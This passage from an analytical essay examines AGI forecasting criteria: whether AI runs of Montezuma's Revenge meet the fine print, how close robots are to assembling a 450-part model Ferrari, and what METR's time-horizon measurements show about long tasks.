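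A second reply is that later models also do well on problems they cannot have seen. The ICPC problems were new, and OpenAI had not trained any model specifically for the contest. Unsolved mathematics problems provide a stronger case, because they have no known answer for a model to memorise. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews its author's January prediction that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer, AI had proved dozens of specialist theorems. The author first decided that the prediction had clearly failed, but then concluded that the journal test was more ambiguous than it had seemed.

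Results like these rule out the idea that models only repeat answers from their training data. They also suggest that the early exam scores were informative, since the systems that were improving at school mathematics developed into systems that can do research mathematics. But this is evidence only that scores on written problems predict performance on harder written problems. Someone could accept all of these results and still doubt that an AI with top marks could run a project for a month or fit the suspension on a model Ferrari.

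## Montezuma's Revenge and the problem of fine print

The weak question's remaining criterion is to explore the 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play. In September 2026 a general-purpose model was recorded playing through level 3, but the person who had set it up doubted that this was enough. The answer depends on the meaning of words such as "learn" and "equivalent", which seemed unproblematic in 2020.

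### Why the game defeated early learning programs

Robert Jaeger designed the game and Parker Brothers published it in 1984, according to *Montezuma's Revenge (video game)*. The player guides an explorer through an underground temple, collecting keys, opening doors and avoiding skulls, snakes and long falls. The first key is visible from the start, but the explorer must climb down ladders, cross a rope and jump over a rolling skull to reach it. The player scores no points until the explorer touches the key, and most mistakes on the way are fatal.

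This is a bad fit for reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that lead to reward. In Breakout, a game about bouncing a ball off a paddle, even random moves sometimes hit the ball and score, so the program soon has something to learn from. In Montezuma's Revenge, random moves almost never score. An Atari game has up to 18 possible actions at each moment. If reaching a reward took exactly ten correct choices in a row, a program choosing at random would manage it about once in 3.6 trillion tries. (Many different routes lead to the real key, so this exaggerates the odds, but the real route also takes far more than ten choices.)

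*Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva et al., 2025) gives scores for Rainbow, a highly optimised program of this kind. Rainbow scored 0 points after 250,000 training steps, 50 after 2.5 million and 544 after 25 million, compared with 4,753 for a human player. The first key is worth 100 points, so an average of 50 probably means Rainbow got the key in about half its games and then died.

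### How much play is 100 hours?

The Atari draws 60 frames a second, so 100 hours is 21.6 million frames. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) counts 30 frames a second, which would halve the figure. Atari researchers usually let a program choose an action once every four frames, which makes 5.4 million choices in 100 hours. On that basis, Rainbow's 2.5 million steps were about 46 hours of play and its 25 million steps about 463 hours. It had hardly begun to explore when it reached the 100-hour limit between those two points.

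The programs that got far into the game used much more. Random Network Distillation, which OpenAI published in 2018, gives the program a bonus for seeing unfamiliar screens. One neural network has fixed random settings, and a second learns to predict its output. The prediction is poor on screens the program has rarely seen, so the error serves as the bonus. Some of its runs found all 24 rooms. Go-Explore, from researchers at Uber, keeps an archive of places it has reached, goes back to a promising one and explores from there. DeepMind's Agent57 trains a family of strategies, some of which explore more than others, and learns which to use when. It was the first program to beat a standard human score on all 57 games of a common Atari benchmark.

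| | Frames of play, approximately | Hours at 60 frames a second | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The criterion | 21.6 million | 100 | 1 |
| Rainbow, longest training above | 100 million | 463 | 5 |
| Random Network Distillation | 2 billion | 9,300 | 93 |
| Go-Explore | 30 billion | 139,000 | 1,400 |
| Agent57 | 100 billion | 463,000 | 4,600 |

Agent57's total is about 53 years of continuous play. A program had already found all the rooms before the weak question opened, so the hard part of the criterion was finding them all within 100 hours. People need far less time. AI Impacts' *Atari early* examines a comparison in which the human players had about two hours of practice at each game.

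Researchers then seem to have stopped working on Montezuma's Revenge. In *What will the highest score of any ML model that is un-augmented* (2021), Metaculus asked for the best score by February 2023 from a program with no built-in knowledge of the game. The median forecast was about 1.08 million points. The answer was 43,791, the lowest value forecasters could choose, so the record had apparently not changed in two years. If researchers had stopped trying to beat it, the low record is weak evidence of what AI can do.

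Forecasters have not been very consistent about this game. *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?* (Anthony, 2017) drew a final estimate of June 2019. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) sets a limit of 30 minutes, 200 times stricter than the weak question's. In November 2025 its estimate was 29 April 2026, while the weak question's median was October 2027. If both estimates reflected what forecasters believed, the game was not the requirement delaying the weak question. But only 62 people had forecast on the 30-minute question, and a quarter of its probability was on dates before late April 2025, which had already passed, so many of them had probably not updated their forecasts for a while.

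### General models at the controls

A language model that accepts images has read about keys, ladders and skulls, so it doesn't have to stumble on a key to learn that keys are worth having. Sasso and colleagues tested how far this knowledge helps by showing GPT-4o four recent frames and a list of actions, and asking what it would do to beat the game. It correctly named the goal of retrieving the key but scored 0 because it could not time the jumps, a problem the researchers call a "knowing-doing gap". The same model scored 500 at Gravitar, a shooting game, where Rainbow scored only 199 after 2.5 million steps, so the trouble was specific to games that punish a badly timed move.

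AtariBench tested newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 20 Atari games. Each model played each game ten times for 30 seconds of game time. The game paused while the model chose one to ten actions, then ran them and returned the resulting frames. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 ranked highest on average, and random play ranked near the bottom, so the models generally did better than chance. But they often misjudged which way an object was moving. When the prompt included the whole history of a run, they tended to repeat old sequences of moves whatever the screen showed. Specialised reinforcement-learning programs ranked first on 14 of the 16 games for which they were available.

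That is a poor result for general models, and pausing rules out slow thinking as the cause. But it is weak evidence about the Metaculus criterion. Fu and colleagues avoided games with sparse feedback, so they left out Montezuma's Revenge, and half a minute is too short to show whether a model can explore. They also did not test GPT-6 Astra.

### Krug's video

A September 2026 video by Joey Krug shows GPT-6 Astra playing Montezuma's Revenge through level 3, stopping to think between moves. Krug doubted that the run met the fine print of the weak question.

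The run mattered to forecasters because the game was the only criterion still unmet in Mollick's tally that March. It was also a large improvement on GPT-4o's zero the year before. Getting through three levels takes hundreds of well-timed moves, and a model that could not carry out its plans with the controls would have failed in the first room.

Another Astra run from the same month makes this one easier to believe. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes how an enthusiast called CozyBlaze had the model play all of Portal, a three-dimensional puzzle game. The game was paused while the model thought, and the harness then carried out the inputs the model had chosen. The model made 3,336 tool calls. The video lasts about two hours with the thinking cut out, so the model played for roughly two seconds per call. CozyBlaze said nobody should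 treat the run as a benchmark.

### The run against the wording

The limit is "the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play". In 2020 the word "equivalent" was presumably there because learning programs play many copies of a game at once, far faster than a person could, and the fair way to count their experience is by frames. If the limit is counted in frames, time spent thinking while the game is paused doesn't count, and the run was probably well inside the limit unless Krug's model had needed a huge number of earlier attempts. The run may have been inside the limit even on a stricter reading that counts thinking time, since the whole Portal run took only about 24 hours, including thinking.

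A stricter judge could say that "standard controls" means playing as a person plays, and a person at an Atari cannot pause the game. Pausing turns a test of reflexes into a test of planning. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) had models play games from the 1990s. The situation on screen had often changed by the time a model replied, so the benchmark also has a version that pauses. Pausing seems to have got the best models no further, even though they completed 0.48% of the real-time version and 1.6% of the paused one. In real time, those models had reached one checkpoint in one game, worth 4.8% of that game. That averages to 0.48% over ten games, and to exactly 1.6% over the three test games in the paused version. The models of 2025 had other weaknesses that their slowness had obscured. A model as good as Astra might gain a great deal from a pause, because it can find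 a sensible move when it has time.

The criterion allows "just visual inputs", but a screen recording cannot show whether the model received anything else. In the Portal run, the harness supplied the player's position as well as screenshots. Supplying coordinates in Montezuma's Revenge would break the rule, since judging where the explorer stands is much of the difficulty. VideoGameBench applies a strict version of the rule, giving models the raw frames and a basic description of the aims and controls, with no overlays or data from the game's memory. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with a 2025 project in which a Gemini model finished Pokémon Blue with the help of path-finding tools and hints written for that game. A harness can affect results even without hints, as Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

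Some harness is unavoidable, because something has to turn the system's output into joystick signals. A harness that turns "jump right" into the matching signal seems fine, but one that turns "go to the key" into forty correctly timed signals would be playing the game for the system.

Maps and guides to Montezuma's Revenge, a game from 1984, are all over the web. Astra has very likely read some, and may have known where the keys were before it saw the first room. The SAT criterion limits how many past exams can be in the training data, but the game criterion sets no such limit on guides, so a literal judge would have to allow them. Human players read guides too, but following a map is not the kind of exploration that made the game famous. A run that depended on a remembered map would be weak evidence of how the model would do in a game without one. VideoGameBench keeps three of its games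 secret for this reason.

**Learning.** A reinforcement-learning program starts out unable to play, so anything it can do at the end it has learned. A general model may play well on its first attempt, and it is unclear whether it has then learned the game in zero hours, which is under the 100-hour limit, or has not learned it at all. In a middle case, the model fails, writes a note about what killed it and does better next time. Most people would call that learning, even though the model's network has not changed. Someone could tell these cases apart from a log of Astra's attempts, but not from a video of a successful run. If OpenAI had trained the model on this game beforehand, those hours should presumably count towards the 100 as well.

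The criterion requires 24 rooms, the number in the first level, but Krug's video is about levels. A player can finish a level without entering every room, because some rooms hold only extra treasure or lie off the shortest route. A system could therefore finish three levels and still fail this requirement, even though that is surely more impressive than visiting all 24 rooms of the first level without finishing it, which would pass. This mismatch between the criterion and the video is the easiest to resolve, since anyone with the full recording can count the rooms, and if some are missing, the model can be told to visit them all.

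### An earlier claim, in spirit

Twenty months before Krug's cautious assessment of a run of the actual game, koratkar (2025) made a stronger claim on much weaker evidence. In *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, koratkar tested the first version of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, and concluded that the Montezuma criterion was "now satisfied per its original intention".

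Operator had played a simple platform game, not Montezuma's Revenge. koratkar had made the game with another AI model, with graphics chosen so that Operator could make them out. Operator figured out a poorly explained grappling tool on its own, but got stuck on a ladder because it could not see that it was slowly climbing. It asked for help several times, and won after koratkar told it to keep pressing "up" and which message to wait for.

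The essay argues that the hard part of the criterion is cognitive. Earlier programs failed because they lacked any knowledge of what the game's objects were for, which a language model has. On this view, weak vision and poor timing are engineering problems. The essay concedes that the real game's visuals and "motor complexity" seemed far beyond Operator's abilities.

This concedes too much, because the criterion specifies visual input and standard controls, which makes seeing the screen and timing the jumps part of the test. GPT-4o had the understanding but scored nothing. The hints are also a problem, because noticing that the current approach isn't working is a large part of exploring. What koratkar found was promising, and Astra's run suggests that the optimism about engineering was justified, but a forecast that a system will soon be able to do something doesn't show that it can do it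 now.

### Letter or intent?

The main argument for judging by the letter of the criteria is fairness to careful forecasters, who read the criteria and forecast whether they would be met as written. Someone could reasonably have thought that AI would soon be good at games but that nobody would bother to document a run through all 24 rooms. That forecaster would lose points if a judge waived the clause. Judges who go by the spirit of a rule also tend to interpret it to fit what they already believed about AI.

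On the other hand, the 24 rooms matter only as a proxy for some broader ability, and a literal reading of the game criterion can pass or fail a system regardless of that ability. A specialised program that explored every room in 90 hours would meet it but be useless for anything else, so the unified-system clause would have to exclude it. Astra, meanwhile, could fail by missing one treasure room. The committee route also leaves room for judgement.

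Appealing to intent is difficult because the criterion could have had more than one purpose. If it was meant to test whether a system can learn efficiently in an unfamiliar environment, as the 100-hour limit suggests, then Astra's probable knowledge of the game counts heavily against the run, and the intent is stricter than the wording. If it was meant to ensure that a system good at language and mathematics could also do something quite different, the run is close to a clear pass, and pausing and walkthroughs hardly matter. Some forecasters consider the game the most important of the four criteria, and either purpose could be their reason.

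The exact wording doesn't settle everything either. A judge can simply apply "24 rooms" and "100 hours", but has to interpret "learn" by asking what the criterion was for. Judges should probably hold systems to the plain clauses, since complying with them takes little effort, and argue about purpose only where the wording is unclear. For Astra, that would mean a second run with screenshots as the only input, a count of frames that includes failed attempts, and a list of rooms entered. Krug's run suggests that the model could do this. The committee would still have to decide whether a model that had read the map could be said to have learned the game.

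## Assembling a model car: robotics as a requirement

The strong question's remaining criterion requires a system to have "general robotic capabilities" of the kind needed to assemble a 1:8 scale model of the Ferrari 312 T4, a 1979 Formula One car, from instructions a person could read. Nobody seems to have shown a robot building one. In recent studies, robots have assembled furniture in at most seven stages, while the car's manual has 112.

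### What is in the box

The criterion links to assembly guides from the publisher DeAgostini, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of the question. Scalemates' *Ferrari 312 T4 F1 1979* lists the kit as a "partwork", which customers receive a few pieces at a time. It dates the kit to 2014 and names Centauria and Agora Models as other sellers. Agora Models' *1979 Ferrari 312 T4* lists about 450 die-cast metal and plastic parts, which make a car 55 cm long weighing 2.65 kg.

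The manual divides most stages into numbered steps. Its booklets for stages 1 to 15 and 103 to 112 contain 180 steps, about seven per stage, so the whole car probably takes around 800. Some steps only involve looking at a picture, but others involve fitting six parts. The table gives an example of each skill a builder needs, taken from Centauria's *Build the Ferrari* (2014), which covers stages 1 to 6, and Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 02*, which covers stages 7 to 15.

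| Skill | Example from the manual |
|---|---|
| Reading diagrams | Connect twelve ignition leads to the right pins by following numbered photographs |
| Finding parts | Tell apart six intake trumpets of slightly different heights, whose numbers appear only on the packaging |
| Grasping | Pick up a tiny fuel injector with tweezers, and hold a trumpet without denting its mesh |
| Tight insertion | Push pins into their holes, and file the holes wider if the pins don't fit |
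| Screwing | Tighten a wheel screw fully, then loosen it half a turn so that the wheel can rotate |
| Noticing and repairing errors | Compare the finished stage with a photograph and correct any differences |

The screws alone could stop a robot from completing the model. The manual lists 16 types, the smallest 1.7 mm thick and 3 mm long. Types J and N have the same size, colour and head shape but different threads, because J goes into plastic and N into metal. The manual presents this list as complete, but Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 12*, the last booklet, also calls for types R, S and T. A person would just use the screws that came with that stage, but a robot that relied on the list would be stuck.

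The builder also has to undo finished work. Stage 106 requires removing the rear wing, the shock absorbers and several screws to make room for a new suspension support, then putting the shock absorbers back on. The booklet refers back to stage 75 for anyone who has forgotten how. Other steps need patience more than skill, such as sanding chrome off a part so that glue will stick, or waiting several hours for decals to dry. A careful hobbyist can manage all of this, and the makers recommend the kit for anyone aged 14 or over.

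### What the wording allows

The criterion allows "the equivalent" of this kit, or a "sufficiently similar" demonstration. Some flexibility is sensible, since this kit may be hard to find (Agora's limited edition ran to 60 sets). But developers would naturally choose the easiest kit they could defend, and the criterion doesn't specify whether equivalence depends on the number of parts, the size of the screws or the length of the manual. It's unclear where the cutoff falls between a 30-part snap-together car, which surely wouldn't count, and a 450-part model motorcycle, which surely would. "Satisfactorily" is also vague, so someone would have to decide whether a finished car with two ignition leads swapped passes.

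"Appropriate actuators" means that the robot can have whatever motors, arms and hands suit the job. The phrase seems intended to keep the test focused on software, so that a capable system doesn't fail because of poor hardware. Read generously, it would also permit a workbench with a clamp shaped for every part and a separate screwdriver for every type of screw, in which case the engineers who built the workbench would have solved much of the problem in advance. The words "general robotic capabilities" count against such a setup, but the criterion requires only one demonstration, and one build cannot show that a robot's abilities are general.

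The instructions only have to be readable by a person, so developers could replace the photographs with a thousand exact sentences. They could also let the robot practise on the same kit hundreds of times. The strong question limits neither this practice nor training on the exam questions. A robot that had memorised the movements would hardly need instructions. "Autonomously" presumably rules out a person pushing in the difficult parts. It is less clear whether a person may sort the parts into trays beforehand, or hand over a new screw when the robot loses one.

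### How errors compound

Suppose assembling the car takes 300 steps, well under the estimate above, and a robot gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and any error ruins the build, the robot's chance of finishing is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

| Reliability of each step | Chance of finishing 300 steps | Chance of finishing 800 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 0.03% |
| 99.9% | 74% | 45% |
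| 99.99% | 97% | 92% |

According to The Robot Report, the robotics company Generalist AI reports that its GEN-1 model averages a 99% success rate on a set of tasks, up from 64% for its predecessor. Generalist calls this production-level performance. That may be true in a factory where a worker can fix an occasional failure, but a robot that had to complete 300 such tasks in a row would usually fail at least once.

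A robot that usually fails could still meet the criterion, because it requires only one demonstration and doesn't limit the number of attempts. With a 5% chance of finishing each time, a robot would have about a 64% chance of completing at least one car in 20 attempts. As with the Turing test, a success is much stronger evidence if the developers also report the failures.

The calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes that every error ends the build. People often drop screws and pick them up again. If the robot in the example could detect and repair nine out of ten of its errors, only one step in a thousand would end the build, and its chance of finishing 300 steps would rise from 5% to 74%. GEN-1 can repair some errors. When someone bumped a washer out of its grip, the robot could put the washer down and grasp it again.

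The assumption of independence may be too optimistic, because a slightly crooked part makes the next one harder to fit. When a robot built structures from Duplo bricks in *BRICKCRAFT* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), failures tended to come late in a build, probably because bricks that were not quite pressed together had accumulated.

### How close robots are

In 2018, Quang-Cuong Pham's group in Singapore used two industrial robot arms to assemble the frame of an IKEA chair in about twenty minutes. The robot located the parts and fitted them together, following a sequence of steps that engineers had programmed for that chair. More recent projects have replaced much of the programming with learning, but each covers only some of the skills needed to assemble the model car.

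Reading the manual is probably no longer the hardest part. In *Manual2Skill*, Tie, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave the language model GPT-4o the pages of IKEA manuals and a photograph of the parts. The model worked out what each part was for and which parts to join at each step. A second neural network estimated each part's final position, and ordinary planning software moved the robot's arms. For 50 pieces of furniture with six or fewer parts, GPT-4o's plan was exactly right 62% of the time. It also produced correct plans for a toy car axle and a model aircraft in every trial, although no robot built them. GPT-4o is now old, and a current model would presumably make fewer mistakes.

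The physical results were more limited. In a simulation that left out the robot arms, the system assembled 29 of the 50 pieces. With real arms and four IKEA products, it completed between 60% and 85% of the steps, depending on the product. People first cropped the manual's pictures to remove distractions such as nails and human figures, and they pushed the parts together by hand once the robot had brought them close. The system did not screw anything in. Even when the researchers supplied the correct positions, the robot completed only 72.5% to 90% of the steps, because it often could not find a collision-free path.

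Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FurnitureVLA*, had a robot do the joining too. They used a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, to control two arms that assembled a full-size IKEA side table and chair. They trained it on 50 demonstrations of the table and 100 of the chair, in which a person steered the arms using a virtual-reality headset. The model also learned to estimate how much of the current step it had completed, and moved on to the next when the estimate was high enough.

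The robot finished the table in 73% of 15 runs and the chair in 40%. In separate tests of the table's four steps, it succeeded at least 93% of the time on each. Four steps at 93% would all succeed about 75% of the time, so the compounding calculation fits well here, though 15 runs are too few for the match to be strong evidence. Adding simulated demonstrations to the training raised the success rate on the table to 93%.

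This is impressive work, but it falls far short of assembling the Ferrari. The robot followed a short instruction for each step instead of reading a manual. Magnets replaced the screws and pulled parts together once they were within about a centimetre of each other, and every part started within 3 cm of its usual place. In simulation, the success rate averaged 80% across three pieces of furniture, but it fell to 18% when Ma and colleagues cut the permitted error to a quarter (2.5 mm for small parts). A screw 1.7 mm thick has to be much closer than 2.5 mm to its hole.

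Yu and colleagues tested tighter fits with Duplo bricks, which have to line up before they lock. Their system works out an assembly order from a digital 3D design and highlights the brick in the camera image that the next one should attach to. After training on 865 demonstrations in total, it placed 86% of bricks correctly in single-step tests, and did about as well on new structures as on familiar ones. Without readings of the force on the gripper, success on a set of familiar structures dropped from 90% to 67.5%, because the robot sometimes let go before a brick had locked.

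For longer builds, such as the pyramid, stairs and house on the *BrickCraft* project website, a person placed the first brick and the robot collected the rest from fixed rails. The robot fully succeeded less often as the builds got longer. The system compares a camera image with the expected result after each step, much as a builder following the Ferrari manual would, but Yu and colleagues left repairing failures to future work.

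| | Read a manual? | Trained on the object? | Help from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair robot (2018) | No | No, engineers programmed it for the chair | Planned the steps |
| Tie and colleagues (2025) | Yes | No, on other furniture | Cropped the pictures and made the insertions |
| Yu and colleagues (2026) | No, used a 3D design | On the bricks, but not on every structure | Sorted the bricks and placed the first one |
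| Ma and colleagues (2026) | No | Yes | Set out the parts and replaced the screws with magnets |

None of these robots worked entirely unaided. Ma and colleagues' robot came closest, since it needed no help once the parts were in place, but it also had the most training on the object itself.

More general robot models could reduce the need for that training. Generalist's GEN-1.5, released in August 2026, can attempt a new task after one demonstration. According to tbreak, a technology news site, the demonstration lasts 3 to 12 seconds and serves as a prompt, so the model's network doesn't change. But IoT Tech News (2026) reports that the success rates are modest and the tasks are short and simple. The model also retains only the last 30 seconds, so other software would have to keep track of a build that takes many hours. Showing the robot each step might also not be allowed, because a demonstration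 is not obviously a "human-readable instruction".

Google DeepMind's models have shown more of the finger skills needed to assemble the kit. *Gemini Robotics 2*, from July 2026, lists screwing in a light bulb and tying knots, along with some tasks the model had not trained on. A light bulb is much easier to hold than a 3 mm screw, but it also has to go in straight and turn. *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, the page for the version released that November, advertises "human-level dexterity" with hands that can move in 22 independent ways, but gives no success rates. Videos of good runs are little evidence of reliability, although the strong question requires only one good run.

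### Language models at the controls

A robot that builds the car but can't hold a conversation would fail the unified-system clause. One way to get a single system that does both is to have a general language model control the robot. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie et al., 2026) tested this approach at Anthropic. In one set of tests, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google controlled a simulated arm in a kitchen to do tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. The models completed between 0% and 5.5% of the tasks, even though the simulation paused while each model generated its response. Claude Mythos Preview had the highest success rate.

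Much of the difficulty was in judging positions. Mythos Preview's success rate on ten tasks rose from 6% to 32% when the researchers added a cursor that the model could move over the camera image to find out what was there and how far away it was. Extra reasoning made little difference for the Claude models, which suggests that they weren't failing because they lacked a plan.

The language models did far better when a VLA proposed each movement and they could accept, change or replace it. But on familiar tasks, every combination did worse than the VLA alone. Mythos Preview, the strongest model overall, overruled good suggestions too often. Its judgement was more useful on three new tasks that the VLA could never complete by itself, and it succeeded in a significant share of attempts. This is some evidence that general intelligence helps a robot in situations its training didn't cover, such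 as when a screw isn't in the table.

Ma and colleagues report a less encouraging result for a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. They used it to check images once a second and decide when each step of the furniture assembly was complete, while their own trained VLA moved the arms. In simulation, the success rate averaged 6%, compared with 80% when the VLA judged its own progress. They tested only one way of using Astra, and a better harness might get much better results. Still, the result means that a language model good enough for the strong question's exam can't build a table simply by being put in control of a capable robot.

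Such a combination may also break the unified-system clause, just as a language model might by using a separate program to play the Atari game. The Gemini robotics release has the same problem, since The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes it as three models working together. A committee would probably be lenient if the parts came from one developer and worked on many tasks, since people also have different brain regions for language and movement.

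### Why require a body?

Berman and colleagues describe two mistakes that no written exam would have revealed. Claude Opus 4.6, steering a real four-legged robot, recognised a small bin ahead but concluded it was out of the way. The robot walked into the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast, looking for a table, saw its reflection in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door. A system can know a lot about objects in general and still be wrong about the one in front of it. Assembling a model car repeatedly tests whether a system is right about the particular objects it is handling, because a part in the wrong place won't fit.

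Robotics also matters to anyone interested in how AGI would affect work. Electricians, nurses and cooks work with their hands, so if AI could do only desk jobs, a large share of paid work would still need people. Such AI would also not meet the survey definition of human-level AI, which requires machines that can do every task. A forecaster who wants to know when machines could replace workers in general therefore has good reason to want a physical test.

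The model car may not be the best robotics test. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed that a machine should walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. It would have to find the coffee machine, coffee, water and a mug, and work out which buttons to press. This might take only 20 steps, which a robot with 99% reliability at each step would complete about 82% of the time. But nobody can lay out the parts beforehand or train the robot on that kitchen. The coffee test therefore checks adaptability better than the model car does, though it checks precision and persistence less well. The Next Web describes a humanoid robot doing something closer to Wozniak's test than to building the Ferrari. After a single instruction, it picked up a watering can, carried it to some shelves and bent down to put it in the right bin.

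One objection to any physical test is that it can exclude very capable AI. A system that outperformed the best scientists, lawyers and programmers but could not turn a screw would not qualify under the strong question, even though it would change the world and most people would surely call it general. Anyone relying on the question for warning of powerful AI would be warned too late. Many definitions of AGI avoid this problem by covering only cognitive tasks.

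A physical test also makes the date depend on hardware. The phrase "appropriate actuators" means that a bad robotic hand should not count against the software, but a demonstration still needs a good hand, with a sense of touch fine enough for very small screws. If such hands arrive years after software that could use them, the date will reflect progress in manufacturing motors and sensors more than progress in intelligence. Only the two routes that need no demonstration could avoid this problem.

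Another objection is that a person paralysed from the neck down could not build the car, yet nobody would conclude that this person lacks general intelligence. Defenders can reply that the criterion allows for suitable actuators, so the fair comparison is with a paralysed person who has learned to control a robotic arm. They can add that the strong question requires only that some humans can do each task, so it isn't a test that every intelligent being should pass. Both replies are correct, but if failing the test doesn't show that a person lacks general intelligence, it is hard to see why it should show this about a machine. A machine that fails may only lack a suitable body, though passing is still good evidence of physical ability.

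As a compromise, the AI could watch through a camera and instruct a person, who would follow the instructions literally without fixing any mistakes. This would test reading the manual, identifying parts and noticing errors, and a paralysed expert could pass it. It would not test grasping parts or driving screws, so it would be useless for forecasting when robots could do physical work, but it could still suit a forecaster interested only in the other skills.

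The table shows how the choice affects different systems, assuming that the other three criteria of the strong question stay the same.

| System | With the assembly criterion | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Leading language model with no robot | Fails | Could qualify if it passes the two-hour Turing test and meets the exam and coding thresholds |
| Language model that directs a separate robot controller | Could qualify if it builds the car and the committee accepts the combination as one system | Could qualify on the language model's results alone |
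| Robot trained only to build this car | Fails the conversation, exam and coding tests | Fails for the same reasons |
| One model that passes the written tests and moves a robot well enough to build the car | Could qualify if it also passes the Turing test | Could qualify if it also passes the Turing test |

No existing system has demonstrably qualified in either column. The assembly criterion probably explains part of the three-year gap between the weak and strong questions' median dates, since the leading language models seem much closer to passing the strong question's written tests than any robot is to assembling the model Ferrari. Without the assembly criterion, the strong question's date would depend mainly on when someone runs a long adversarial Turing test and a machine passes it.

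## Long tasks and learning in new environments: what the criteria leave out

Apart from assembling the model car, no single task in the strong question lasts longer than a two-hour conversation. MMLU is long, but its questions are independent, so a system could forget each one after answering it without lowering its score. The weak question's Atari game goes on for longer, but neither question requires a system to run a project on a computer for several days, to notice that its plan has failed and find another, or to use what it learns this month to do better work next month. Employers expect new recruits to do all of this. The first two abilities are part of long-horizon agency, which means pursuing a goal through many dependent steps over hours or days without human help.

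The car kit takes about 800 steps, some of which undo earlier work, and the Montezuma run took hundreds of well-timed moves. Both tasks therefore require persistence, but only of a narrow kind. The kit's manual fixes the order of the steps and shows what each finished stage should look like, so the builder rarely has to decide what to do next. The game's rules never change, and a player who dies can try again. Developers may also let a system practise on the same kit or game beforehand, which is impossible with a project that has never existed before.

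### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of long tasks comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Collect more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can mark the result.
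2. Pay skilled people to attempt them with the same instructions as the AI. The geometric mean of the successful times is the length of the task. Where there is no reliable time, use an estimate.
3. Run the AI on each task six times, in a harness that gives it tools.
4. Fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the AI's success rate against the logarithm of task length. The logarithm makes a doubling from one minute to two count the same as a doubling from four hours to eight.
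5. Read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has two parameters, the 50% horizon *h* and a steepness *β*. METR (2026) gives the horizon at success rate *p* as *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*). Solving for *p* gives the chance of success on a task of length *t* as 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*). An AI with a 50% horizon of two hours and a steepness of 1 would have the following fitted chances of success.

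| Time the task takes a skilled person | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

This AI's 80% horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. If the steepness were 0.5, the curve would be flatter and the 80% horizon would be seven and a half minutes, but the 50% horizon would still be two hours.

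Many employers would care more about the 99% horizon. It is 73 seconds on the curve in the table, but that figure is unreliable. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026), one of the method's main authors, thinks that measuring it would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. Several of the benchmarks in the Metaculus questions, or closely related ones, have fault rates above 2%.

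A horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work by itself. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An AI's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks at its 50% horizon. METR found that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying a task it has failed would therefore help less often than the 50% figure suggests.

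### From 50 minutes to a working week

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the best models, with a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. The longest horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The table's figures up to early 2026 come from Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026). The last row comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, a technology news site.

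| Year | Model | 50% horizon, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 6 hours |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |
| Late 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | One working week |

Faisal gives the latest doubling time as about 3.6 months, nearly twice as fast as the original trend.

METR's spring 2026 task set could not have produced the last figure, because METR considered any measurement above 16 hours on it unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI,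 and its staff found none of them clearly useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was a good choice.

### How far to trust the figures

The most common criticism of METR's tasks is that they come with complete instructions and a clear measure of success, while real work involves half-stated aims, colleagues and years of background. METR mostly agrees. It compares its horizons to what a new employee or a freelancer could do without knowing the project, and its original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks. The figures also apply mainly to software. Kwa reports that horizons are similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use. Claude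 Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, so it would probably have failed Wozniak's test.

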